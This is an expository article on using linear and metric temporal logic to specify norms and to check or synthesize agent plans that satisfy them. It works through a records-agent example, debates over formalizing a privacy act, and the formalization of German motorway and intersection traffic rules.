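# Temporal-logic methods for selecting and generating agent plans that provably satisfy norms

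## What it means to prove that a plan obeys a norm

Temporal logic is a branch of formal logic for statements about the order of events, such as "the train never moves while a door is open" or "every request gets an answer". Computer scientists use it to specify how a program should behave and then to prove, by algorithm, that it does. Researchers in artificial intelligence have applied the same methods to agents, meaning robots or programs that choose their own actions, and to the norms that apply to them. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, such as a statute, a company policy or a custom of the road. An agent can break a norm, unlike a law of physics.

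In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of actions. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) use the word this way in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*. When an action can have more than one outcome, a fixed sequence is often not enough, and the plan has to be a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far, called a strategy or a policy. Proving that a plan obeys a norm means showing that no course of events the plan can lead to breaks the norm. Every such proof is about a model of the agent and its surroundings, because the model determines which courses of events are possible.

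### Origins

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic into the study of programs. Earlier proofs of correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and halt, for which it is enough to relate the output to the input. An operating system is meant to keep running, so it has no final output. Pnueli proposed judging such programs by how their states follow one another, and singled out two kinds of property. Invariance means that something holds at every moment of every run, and eventuality means that one situation always eventually leads to another. He borrowed two operators from tense logic, G for "henceforth always" and F for "it will be that", and showed that an algorithm can decide any formula built from them for a system with finitely many states. His definition of a system was very general, and he mentioned robot-driving programs as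 an example.

The interest in norms came from research on multi-agent systems, where many programs, often with different owners, act in one environment. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. It proposes social laws, such as "keep to the right of the path", under which each programmer gives up some plans and can rely on the others to do the same. This guarantee holds only while everyone obeys, and later work assumed that some agents would not. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines the field around agents that can decide whether to follow a norm. It draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, because a system also needs rules for what happens after a violation. The field never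 settled on one definition of a norm. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) illustrates part of the difficulty with a ticket gate, which can physically prevent someone from riding without a valid ticket, whereas no gate can make an autonomous agent carry out a duty.

### The records agent and its model

The running example is a records agent working for an office that wants a report based on personal data. The agent has five actions: request (a court order), collect, read, delete and report. Under its two norms, it must never hold personal data without an order, and if it does, it must delete the data before reading them. The norms adapt a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, from Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014). That act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information before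 anyone accesses it is a defence. The agent's first norm is stricter, since it covers holding as well as collecting.

The usual model for such an agent is a transition system, which consists of a set of states and a relation linking each state to the states that can come next. A state of the records agent consists of three yes-or-no items: whether an order is in force, whether the agent holds personal data, and whether it has read any. All three are "no" at the start. Requesting an order can lead to two states, because the court may grant or refuse it. Once granted, an order stays in force. The agent can collect data, and then holds it, with or without an order, since nothing physical prevents unlawful collection. It can read or delete only data it holds, and it can report only after it has read something. After any action, the environment may also deliver personal data that nobody asked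 for.

A real records system contains database rows and scanned letters, which the model represents with three items. A labelling function connects the two by mapping each state to the set of atomic propositions (basic true-or-false facts) that hold there. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) writes this function as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states and AP the set of propositions. For the records agent, the propositions are *hold*, *authorised* and the name of the step just taken, and formulas can refer only to these. If the function labels a state *authorised* when the "order" is really a letter from a solicitor, the proof will still succeed despite the wrong label.

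A trace is the sequence of label sets that results as the agent carries out a plan. Suppose the court grants the first request and the agent goes on to collect, read and report. The trace is then

∅, {request, authorised}, {collect, hold, authorised}, {read, hold, authorised}, {report, hold, authorised}

where ∅, the empty set, stands for the starting state.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about later steps of a trace to the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Its grammar is short, and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses what is in essence still the standard one:

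φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atomic proposition. X ("next") and U ("until") are the basic temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ, next | φ is true at step i + 1 | X authorised: at the next step an order is in force |
| F φ, eventually | φ is true at step i or some later step | F report: the agent reports sooner or later |
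| G φ, always | φ is true at step i and every later step | G ¬collect: the agent never collects |
| φ U ψ, until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 | ¬read U delete: a deletion comes, and no reading before it |
| φ W ψ, weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at step i and every later step | ¬collect W authorised: no collecting before there is an order, which may never come |

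A formula is true of a trace when it is true at the trace's first step. The records agent's norms and its goal now read:

- Norm 1: G(hold → authorised)
- Norm 2: G((hold ∧ ¬authorised) → (¬read U delete))
- Goal: F report

Norm 1 is a safety property because every violation shows after finitely many steps, when the agent holds data and has no order. The goal is a liveness property because no finite beginning of an infinite trace rules out a later report. Norm 2 combines a safety part, "no reading before deletion", with a liveness part, "deletion comes". It is also a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that comes into force because another norm has been broken. Governatori doubts that LTL can express obligations properly, but that dispute concerns how the formulas are written.

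Five runs show how the formulas sort traces.

| Run | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| request (granted), collect, read, report | true | true | true |
| request (refused), delivery, delete | false | true | false |
| request (refused), collect, read, report | false | false | true |
| request (refused), delivery, request (granted), read, report | false | false | true |
| request (refused), delivery, request (granted), delete, collect, read, report | false | true | true |

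In the second run, the delivery alone violates Norm 1, although the agent did nothing wrong. In the fourth run, the agent has an order by the time it reads the data, but Norm 2 still fails. The data arrived without an order, which triggered the requirement "¬read U delete", and only a deletion ends that requirement. The English sentence "data held without an order must be deleted before being read" could be taken to mean that a late order removes the need to delete, but the formula does not allow this.

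### Traces that end

LTL originally described infinite traces, which suits operating systems because they are meant to run indefinitely, but most plans finish. LTLf, the variant for finite traces, has the same grammar. People had applied LTL formulas to finite traces for years without much attention to what that changes. De Giacomo and Vardi worked out the differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

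The last step of a finite trace has no next step, so X φ ("next φ") is false there whatever φ is. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which means "if there is a next step, φ is true at it". As *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) notes, weak next is always true at the last step. F report ("eventually report") now means that report is true at some point by the end of the trace, so the end of the run settles whether the formula holds, which an infinite trace can leave open forever.

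Nested temporal operators express much less on a finite trace than on an infinite one. On an infinite trace, G F report is true when the agent reports infinitely often. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when the last step is a report, and De Giacomo and Vardi show that F G report is equivalent there. A formula copied from a textbook on operating systems into a planning problem can therefore express a different rule from the one intended.

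Norm 2 carries over, but a run violates it if the run stops while the agent still has unlawful data that it has neither read nor deleted, because U requires the deletion to happen. If the norm used W instead of U, the same run would comply.

### From formula to automaton

Algorithms do not work on the formula directly. They first turn it into an automaton, a finite state machine that goes through the trace one step at a time and ends in an accepting state if the formula is true of it. The conversion rests on splitting each operator into a demand on the present step and a demand on the rest:

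- φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step.
- G φ is true now if φ is true now and G φ is true of whatever steps remain.

Applying these two rules repeatedly to Norm 2 produces only three different requirements on the remaining trace: Norm 2 itself, Norm 2 together with "¬read U delete", and a requirement that no trace can satisfy. Each requirement becomes a state of the automaton.

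| State | Next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (accepting) | hold without authorised, and neither read nor delete | Owing |
| Clear | hold without authorised, with read and no delete | Broken |
| Clear | anything else | Clear |
| Owing | delete | Clear |
| Owing | read without delete | Broken |
| Owing | anything else | Owing |
| Broken | anything | Broken |

Clear is the only accepting state, because a trace that stops there leaves only a G formula and no more steps that could violate it. A deletion is still due if the trace stops in Owing. On the fourth run in the earlier table, the automaton stays in Clear through the refused request, moves to Owing at the delivery, stays there when the court grants the second request, and goes to Broken at the read.

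Every LTLf formula can be converted in this way into a deterministic finite automaton (one with exactly one move for each possible step) that accepts a trace if and only if the trace satisfies the formula (*Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, 2026). According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, or singly exponentially if the automaton may have several possible moves for the same step. Norm 2 needs only three states, but a long list of norms joined by "and" may need many more. Infinite traces have no last state, so they need a different kind of automaton, which accepts a trace based on which states it visits infinitely often.

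### The form of the result

Every result in this field has the form *in model M, under assumptions E, plan P satisfies formula F*, where F is any formula, not the operator "eventually". The first traffic law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's work is an early example. M is an n-by-n grid on which robots move one cell at a time, and the law makes every robot follow one fixed route through the whole grid. E is the assumption that all robots obey the law. Under that assumption, they never collide, and each can reach any target in a number of steps at most proportional to n². Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against all movement would also prevent collisions but would be useless. For this reason, F usually combines the norms with a goal.

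The records agent could follow this plan: *request until the court grants an order, immediately deleting anything that arrives before then; afterwards collect, read and report.* To check the plan against a norm, an algorithm runs the model, the plan and the norm's automaton together and explores every combination of states they can reach. The search ends because there are finitely many combinations. It produces either a proof that the plan obeys the norm or a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates it.

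The plan provably satisfies Norm 2 without any assumptions about the court or the deliveries. Whenever unlawful data arrive, the agent's next action deletes them, so the norm can be violated only if somebody switches the agent off in between. The plan does not satisfy Norm 1 without such assumptions. In the counterexample, the court refuses a request and data are then delivered. No change of plan after the refusal can help, because the agent does not control the delivery. Norm 1 becomes provable once E contains the condition that no data arrive before an order is in force. To prove that the plan reaches its goal, E must also contain the condition that the court does not refuse forever. The plan is the same in all three cases, but the guarantees depend on quite different assumptions.

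If the modeller knows how likely each outcome is, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which every action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. The result then takes the form "P satisfies F with probability at least p". Suppose, for illustration, that the court grants each request with probability 0.7 and that a delivery follows any action with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability that the plan above keeps Norm 1. The plan keeps the norm if the court grants the first request. If the court refuses and no delivery follows, the agent is back where it began and again has probability x of keeping the norm. So x = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.96. This result no longer needs the assumption about deliveries in E, but it depends on two estimated probabilities in M.

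So far the plan has been given and the task has been to check it, which is model checking. Synthesis takes M, E and F and either constructs a plan P that makes the statement true or establishes that none exists. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the probabilistic branch, describes a clear shift from model checking to synthesis. Shams and colleagues make a related distinction for agents with norms, between selecting from ready-made plans and generating new ones.

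Generating a plan that obeys a norm is harder than checking one. De Giacomo and Vardi classify model checking for LTLf as PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Synthesis has to find a plan that works whatever the uncontrollable part of the world does. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) proves that this is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

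## Writing obligations, prohibitions and permissions as formulas

Proving that a plan satisfies a formula shows that the plan obeys a norm only if the formula expresses that norm correctly. A norm can be written as a compliance specification, which is true of exactly the traces that obey it, or as a violation specification, which is true of exactly the traces that break it. Each is the negation of the other, so an author can write whichever is easier. The records agent's Norms 1 and 2 are compliance specifications. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses violation specifications because a learning agent can then receive a penalty whenever one comes true.

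### Triggers and deadlines

Most norms apply only under some condition. Let β be the condition that triggers the norm, α what the norm requires, and δ the deadline. A punctual obligation requires α at the step where β holds. A maintenance obligation requires α at every step from the trigger to the deadline, and an achievement obligation requires it at least once before the deadline. The violation specifications below come from Neufeld and colleagues. The last column is the negation of the middle one, rewritten with W ("weak until").

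| Norm | Violation specification | Compliance specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation: α whenever β | F(β ∧ ¬α) | G(β → α) |
| Prohibition: no α whenever β | F(β ∧ α) | G(β → ¬α) |
| Maintenance obligation: after β, keep α up to δ | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | G(β → (α W (α ∧ δ))) |
| Achievement obligation: after β, α before δ | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | G(β → (¬δ W (α ∧ ¬δ))) |

In one example, a merchant in a simple computer game has to visit the market before sunset after leaving home. The violation specification is F(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)), which means that at some step the merchant is at home and from then on stays away from the market until sundown. A bank's rule that customers keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account is a maintenance obligation. A prohibition with a deadline, such as "delete nothing until the audit", is also a maintenance obligation, with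 ¬delete in place of α.

Under the achievement formula, an agent can violate the obligation only if the deadline δ eventually occurs, because ¬α U δ is false otherwise. An agent therefore complies if it ends its run before the deadline or postpones the deadline forever. Adding a deadline changes the norm from a liveness property, G(β → F α), to a safety property, whose violation can be detected when the deadline arrives.

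### Whether the deadline itself counts

Suppose the office tells the records agent that once it has collected data, it must report before an audit and must not delete anything until the audit. If the agent reports or deletes in the same step in which the audit begins, it breaks the norm under the formulas in the table, because φ U ψ constrains φ only at the steps before ψ becomes true. The formula ¬report U audit is true as long as no report comes before the audit step, so a report in that step is late. The formula ¬audit U delete only requires that no audit comes before the deletion step, so a deletion in the audit step is still a violation.

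Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the deadline step the opposite way for both obligations and prohibitions. In their definitions, an agent violates an obligation only if it has still not acted at the deadline step, and violates a prohibition only if it performs the forbidden act before the deadline. They write these conditions with past-time operators such as "since", which let a formula pick out the exact step where the violation occurs. Written with the operators used so far, the two conventions differ by one conjunct.

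| Violation specification | If the agent acts in the audit step |
|---|---|
| F(collect ∧ (¬report U audit)) | the report is late |
| F(collect ∧ (¬report U (audit ∧ ¬report))) | the report is on time |
| F(collect ∧ (¬audit U delete)) | the deletion breaks the norm |
| F(collect ∧ (¬audit U (delete ∧ ¬audit))) | the deletion is allowed |

In English, a deadline can include or exclude the time it names. "Pay by 31 March" includes the 31st, while "arrive before dinner" excludes dinner. If each step of the model lasts a day, a formula that includes the named step gives the agent one more day to comply than a formula that excludes it.

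A rule's author also has to decide what happens after a missed deadline. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) compares an invoice payable within 30 days with a wedding cake due before the party. The customer still owes the money on day 31, but the cake is no longer wanted after the party. The achievement formula is enough for the cake, but the invoice also needs G(invoice → F pay), so that a late payer is still obliged to pay. A fine for lateness is another norm, triggered by the violation.

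### Permissions as exceptions

An agent cannot violate a permission, so a permission has no violation specification. It matters because it affects other norms. Deontic logicians call the mere absence of a contrary obligation a weak permission, and an explicit exception to an obligation or prohibition a strong permission. In LTL, an author can write a strong permission into the trigger of the norm it limits. If p is generally obligatory but the agent may do otherwise when q holds, the compliance specification is G(¬q → p).

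Norm 1 of the records agent already contains an exception of this kind. "Holding personal data is forbidden" and "holding them under a court order is permitted" combine into G(¬authorised → ¬hold), which is equivalent to G(hold → authorised). Priorities between conflicting norms can also be written as exceptions. If one norm requires p when q, a weaker one requires ¬p when r, and q and r can both hold at once, the weaker norm gets the trigger r ∧ ¬q.

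All this requires someone to find every exception before writing the formula. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni automate much of that work in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm starts from rules in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule applies unless another rule overrides it. A theorem prover determines whether each combination of atomic propositions breaks a norm, and the final formula bans every combination that does. Neufeld gives an example with two rules: "if the room is empty, electricity should be saved" and "having the lights off counts as saving electricity". Of the four combinations of *on* and *empty*, only the one where both are true breaks a norm, so the output is G ¬(on ∧ empty). With n propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty propositions require about a million checks, though only once for each set of norms.

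The algorithm handles actions less well because only states carry labels in its models. For instance, to ban cutting down a tree, it has to ban the change from "at a tree" to "at cut wood", which also stops the merchant from walking from a tree into a neighbouring cell where wood already lies. The records agent avoids this problem because its traces include the name of each action.

### Repairing Norm 2

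Norm 2 of the records agent, G((hold ∧ ¬authorised) → (¬read U delete)), forbids reading unlawfully held data even if the court later grants an order. If the office intends a late order to make the data lawful, the formula needs an exception.

Adding the exception to the trigger would not help. The trigger already contains ¬authorised, and it concerns only the step at which the duty begins. The exception belongs where the duty ends:

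Norm 2, repaired: G((hold ∧ ¬authorised) → (¬read U (delete ∨ authorised)))

The earlier run with a late order now satisfies the norm, but the run in which the agent collects and reads without any order still breaks it. In the automaton for Norm 2, an order now leads from Owing back to Clear, just as a deletion does. Every trace that satisfies the old formula also satisfies the new one, so the earlier proof for the agent's plan still holds.

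Logic cannot show that the repair is correct, because that depends on what the office intended. Under the privacy act behind the example, only destroying the data is a defence, so a strict reader might prefer the original formula. Neither version sets a deadline, so an agent could keep unlawful data for years as long as it keeps asking for an order and does not read the data. An office that objects to this needs to add an achievement obligation with a deadline.

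### The dispute over the Privacy Act

The formulas so far describe which traces obey a norm. Governatori argues that this is not enough to represent the norm, citing a section of the act that the records agent's norms leave out. Section 1 of the act bans collecting personal information without a court order, and section 2 makes destroying the information unread a defence. The omitted section, section 3, forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

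Suppose someone without an order collects personal and medical information at the same moment, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection but does not make that collection permitted, so the ban on collecting medical information still applies and the collector has broken it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, in what he calls only a "pseudo empirical validation". All agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

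To write the act in LTL, let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori translates "forbidden" as "always not". In deontic logic "permitted" means "not forbidden", and ¬G¬A is the same as F A, so "A is permitted" becomes "A eventually happens". For compensation he needs a new operator, because "A never happens, and A happens" is a contradiction and can never trigger a duty to compensate. His φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later. The result is:

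- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

The problematic run has no court order at any step. A and D happen at step 1, and B happens at step 2. N1 is true because B follows A, and N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because A happens, which makes its "if" part false. N4 is true because A and D both happen. All four formulas hold, yet the run contains the collection of medical information that the lawyers called illegal. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) raise a similar objection to using temporal logic to check business processes.

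Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in N1 to N4. N2 in effect orders anyone with a court order to collect, since it is false if they never do. Under N4, anyone who is going to collect personal information must also collect medical information at some point. N3 drops the ban on medical information as soon as the trace contains one collection of personal information, lawful or not. In place of the four formulas they offer three that classify whole runs:

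- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every run falls into exactly one class. A run does not satisfy the third formula if nobody collects medical information without an order and every unlawful collection of personal information is followed by a destruction. Such a run is weakly compliant if it contains at least one unlawful collection, and fully compliant otherwise. Governatori's run is violating, because D happens at step 1 without an order. Alechina and colleagues keep his proposition B so readers can compare the two versions, but they would rather write "not accessed until destroyed" as ¬Read U Destroyed and give the destruction a time limit.

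This answers the claim that LTL gives the wrong verdict on the act, but Governatori anticipated such a reply. He concedes that he has refuted only one formalisation, and that someone could first sort the paths of a system and then write formulas to match. He calls this "useless" because people have already done the legal reasoning, and because checking the system against formulas derived from its own paths can only succeed. The second objection does not apply to the three formulas above, because they come from the text of the act. A new agent can fail a check against them, which makes the check informative.

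His first complaint still stands. In section 3 of the act, one permission depends on another. The formula G(¬C → ¬D) omits the word "permitted" because whoever wrote it had already worked out that only a court order permits the collection of personal information. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, a lawyer would add one sentence to the act and section 3 would cover the new case without being edited, but all three formulas would need rewriting.

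Neufeld and colleagues showed in 2022 that no choice of LTL formula can close this gap. They suppose that some LTL formula O(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q", and that it is true of a trace exactly when the trace complies. O(p, q) is then true of any trace that complies with the obligation. Its negation, ¬O(p, q), should mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so ¬O(p, q) must also be true of that trace. A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same trace, so no such O exists.

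The proof relies on the strong requirement that negating the formula also negates the norm. Norm 1 shows why this fails. The negation of G(hold → authorised) is F(hold ∧ ¬authorised), which means that the agent at some point does hold data without an order, not that it is permitted to. Neufeld later traced the whole dispute to two meanings of "representing a norm". Governatori wants a rule that can be reasoned with, while Alechina and colleagues want a description of the traces that obey it. Checking or constructing a plan requires only the description, but the reasoning that leads to it has to come from a deontic logic or a lawyer.

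### Contrary-to-duty obligations

Norm 2 and the act's provision on destroying data are both contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues prove two results about a single formula that must cover both a primary norm and the duty that follows from breaking it.

If the formula requires full compliance, the contrary-to-duty obligation is redundant, because a trace that satisfies the primary norm never triggers it. For the records agent, Norm 1 ∧ Norm 2 is therefore equivalent to Norm 1. If the formula requires only weak compliance, the agent may break a norm as long as it then fulfils the matching contrary-to-duty obligation. The primary norm is then redundant, and the combined formula for the records agent reduces to Norm 2. This reduction assumes that no other norm depends on the primary obligation and that breaking the contrary-to-duty obligation triggers no further duty.

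Weak compliance is often good enough for debts. A creditor who accepts payment within 7 days, or within 15 days with 5 percent interest, may not mind which happens. Weak compliance is not good enough in the "gentle murder" example from deontic logic, which forbids killing but requires anyone who kills to do so gently. A formula for weak compliance would allow any number of killings, provided each was gentle.

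Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni show the same effect in their merchant game. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate with the bandits by giving up its goods. The only way out of the home area leads through danger. Full compliance reduces to G ¬at_danger, which traps the merchant at home. Under weak compliance, the most profitable route goes through two dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided the second. They wanted the merchant to pass through the first area, hand over the goods and avoid the second, and they achieved this only with a separate program that reasons about the norms at each step. They worked out the routes under the two formulas by hand because the tool for enforcing such formulas was still under development.

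Both results are about merging the norms into one formula. Using a separate formula for each norm recovers much of the lost information. In the earlier table of runs, for instance, separate formulas distinguish runs that break only Norm 1 from runs that break both norms. But each formula is still only true or false. Norm 1 is false for a trace with one unlawful holding and for a trace with fifty, so distinguishing them requires counting violations outside the formula.

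Temporal order resolves some puzzles about contrary-to-duty obligations, because the second duty often begins only after the violation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) points out that this does not always work and mentions a case about dogs and warning signs. In its usual form, the case has three rules: there should be no dog; if there is no dog, there should be no sign; and if there is a dog, there should be a sign. When someone has a dog, standard deontic logic can derive both that there should be a sign and that there should not. The dog and the sign are there at the same time, so the order of events does not separate the two duties. Violation specifications avoid the contradiction because they derive no duties. A trace with a dog and a sign throughout breaks only the first rule.

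A newer approach keeps obligations as operators in their own right and builds on LTL. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines temporal operators with "obligatory" and "forbidden", and with default rules that hold unless there is evidence against them. In the gentle murder case, an agent that kills has a duty to kill gently, which implies a duty to kill, while killing is still forbidden. Standard deontic logic treats this pair as a contradiction, but the paper's logic accepts it only once the agent has broken one of the two norms. Deciding whether a theory in the full logic has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it needs memory exponential in the size of the theory. One fragment, which covers classical planning problems with norms in their conditions and goals, translates into LTL with only polynomial growth.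 For rules in that fragment, an author can state permissions and exceptions directly and still use LTL tools.

### Norms that need more than LTL

LTL orders steps but doesn't measure the time between them. If each step lasts exactly a day, thirty nested X operators can express "within 30 days", but steps in most systems vary in length. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so the invoice rule becomes G(invoice → F[0,30] pay), with time in days. The interval [0,30] includes the end of day 30, while [0,30) excludes it. Signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities such as speed or temperature, and it can give a margin instead of a yes or no. For G(speed ≤ 50), a trip with a top speed of 47 has a margin of 3, and one with a top speed of 52 has a margin of −2.

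Some norms compare one run with another. Suppose an office must treat equally qualified applicants alike, and each trace records the handling of one applicant. An office that approves every qualified applicant obeys this norm, as does one that refuses them all, but an office that approves only some of them breaks it. No LTL formula can express this norm, because a system satisfies an LTL formula when each of its traces does, and every trace of the third office could also have come from one of the first two. The third office therefore satisfies any formula that the first two both satisfy.

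Norms like this are hyperproperties, which are properties of sets of traces. The logic HyperLTL can express many of them by adding quantifiers over traces to LTL:

∀π ∀π′ (G(qualified_π ↔ qualified_π′) → G(approve_π ↔ approve_π′))

Any two traces π and π′ that agree on qualifications must agree on approvals. A proof therefore has to cover pairs of traces, and testing applicants one at a time cannot reveal a violation.

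Other norms concern what people can do, whether or not they ever do it. If a customer must always be able to withdraw consent, a run without a withdrawal doesn't show whether the norm holds. The logic CTL* adds the operator E ("there is a continuation in which"), which combines with A ("in every continuation") to express this norm as A G E F withdraw. The formula means that at every point in every run, some continuation includes a withdrawal.

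Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds information about whose choice makes the withdrawal possible. Its formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G φ means the group C has a strategy to keep φ true whatever everyone else does. For the records agent, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G(hold → authorised) is false at the start, because a refusal followed by a delivery breaks Norm 1 whatever the agent does. The formula becomes true if the group also includes the court and the senders. The simplest remedy is to rewrite the norm so that it governs the agent's own action, as G(collect → authorised). Unrequested deliveries then no longer break the norm, and the agent's plan satisfies it without any assumption about them.

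That remedy works because *collect* names an action that only the agent takes. It is harder to determine who brought about a bad outcome when it depends on several agents' choices. Logics of agency add an operator, known as STIT, for "the agent sees to it that φ". In its basic form, it means that the agent's choice guarantees φ whatever the others choose. A duty can then apply to what an agent brings about, which distinguishes collecting data from receiving them. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines this operator with obligations and time measured in steps.

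Adding deadlines to such a logic can have odd effects. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines an obligation to do φ before δ roughly as follows: δ will come, no new violation occurs before it, and a violation occurs at δ unless the agent has seen to it that φ. Under this definition, a duty to do two things before a deadline does not imply a duty to do each of them. An agent also cannot have two obligations with different deadlines at once, so the definition cannot represent someone who owes one payment on Monday and another on Friday.

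## Translating written rules and testing the translation

Terms in a statute often lack the fixed meanings that the terms in the records agent's norms have in its model. German road law, for example, requires drivers to keep a safe distance but gives no general figure in metres. Anyone who turns such a rule into a formula has to decide which facts it refers to, what its vague terms mean, which exceptions apply and how long a driver has to comply.

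### From a road rule to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules in four steps. First, they collected the sources relevant to each rule, including the statute, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Second, they restated the rule in precise prose so that lawyers could check it before it was formalized. Third, they listed the facts mentioned in the restated rule and defined each one in terms of positions, speeds and lane markings. Fourth, they wrote the rule as a temporal-logic formula.

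Restated, the safe-distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the gap. In metric temporal logic, with shortened names, the rule is:

G((same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_starts) → safe_distance)

The past-time operator O ("once") with the interval [0,3] means "at some point in the last three seconds". The exception for cut-ins is part of the trigger, and the three seconds are the deadline.

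Most of the legal content is in the proposition *safe_distance*, which is true when the gap is larger than

d = v²/2a − w²/2b + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, a its maximum deceleration and t its reaction time, while w and b are the speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle ahead. The paper sets a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds, a reaction time that suits an automated car. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), d is about 11 metres. A reaction time of one second would raise d to about 32 metres without changing the temporal formula.

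The other rules needed similar decisions. Each percentage below is the share of vehicles that satisfied the formula, out of more than 2,500 recorded on German motorways.

| Rule | Some of the decisions behind the formula | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | reaction time, braking power, three seconds after a cut-in | 62.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | with a clear lane, "abruptly" means harder than 2 m/s² | 94.93% |
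| Keep to the speed limits | the driver can see 200 metres ahead | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic | "impede" means driving at least 15 m/s below the possible speed | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | in slow traffic, up to 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster is allowed | 99.17% |
| Do not stop | speeds within 0.01 m/s of zero count as standing | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | a U-turn begins at 90 degrees to the lane | 100% |
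| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | "congestion" means three vehicles ahead at 10 km/h or less | 100% |
| All of these rules | | 36.56% |

Just over a third of the vehicles obeyed every rule, although each recording lasted only several seconds. The reaction time of 0.3 seconds is short for a human driver, and a more realistic one would have lowered the safe-distance score further. A planner that must satisfy these formulas will therefore drive differently from most of the people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated cars to follow the rules without disrupting traffic because they react faster than people.

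The three scores of 100 percent are weak evidence that the formulas are right, because a formula that is true of every trace would also have scored 100 percent. No recorded vehicle stopped, turned round or reversed, and the emergency-lane rule never applied, so the scores show only that these formulas raised no false alarms.

The printed definition of unnecessary braking has "implies" where it should have "and". Under it, a car brakes unnecessarily if and only if "the car is decelerating *implies* that it does so abruptly and without reason". An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the definition counts every car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily. Almost 95 percent of the vehicles passed, so the program that checked them is very unlikely to have used the printed version. Anyone who copied the definition from the paper could find the mistake by testing it on a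 single car travelling at constant speed.

A later paper by the same group, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), covers stop signs. The law requires drivers to stop and give way. The formula defines stopping as standing still for three seconds with the stop line less than a metre ahead. About 90 percent of recorded vehicles satisfied the formula. This is low because most of them never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. The vehicles that violated it mostly rolled through slowly, or stopped on or just past the line.

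The stop-sign formula also depends on the paper's assumption that each trace contains only one junction. When a car passes the line, the formula requires that the car *once* stood still at a stop line. This "once" has no time interval, so it reaches back to the start of the trace. On a trace with two junctions, a driver who stopped properly at the first could roll through the second without violating the formula.

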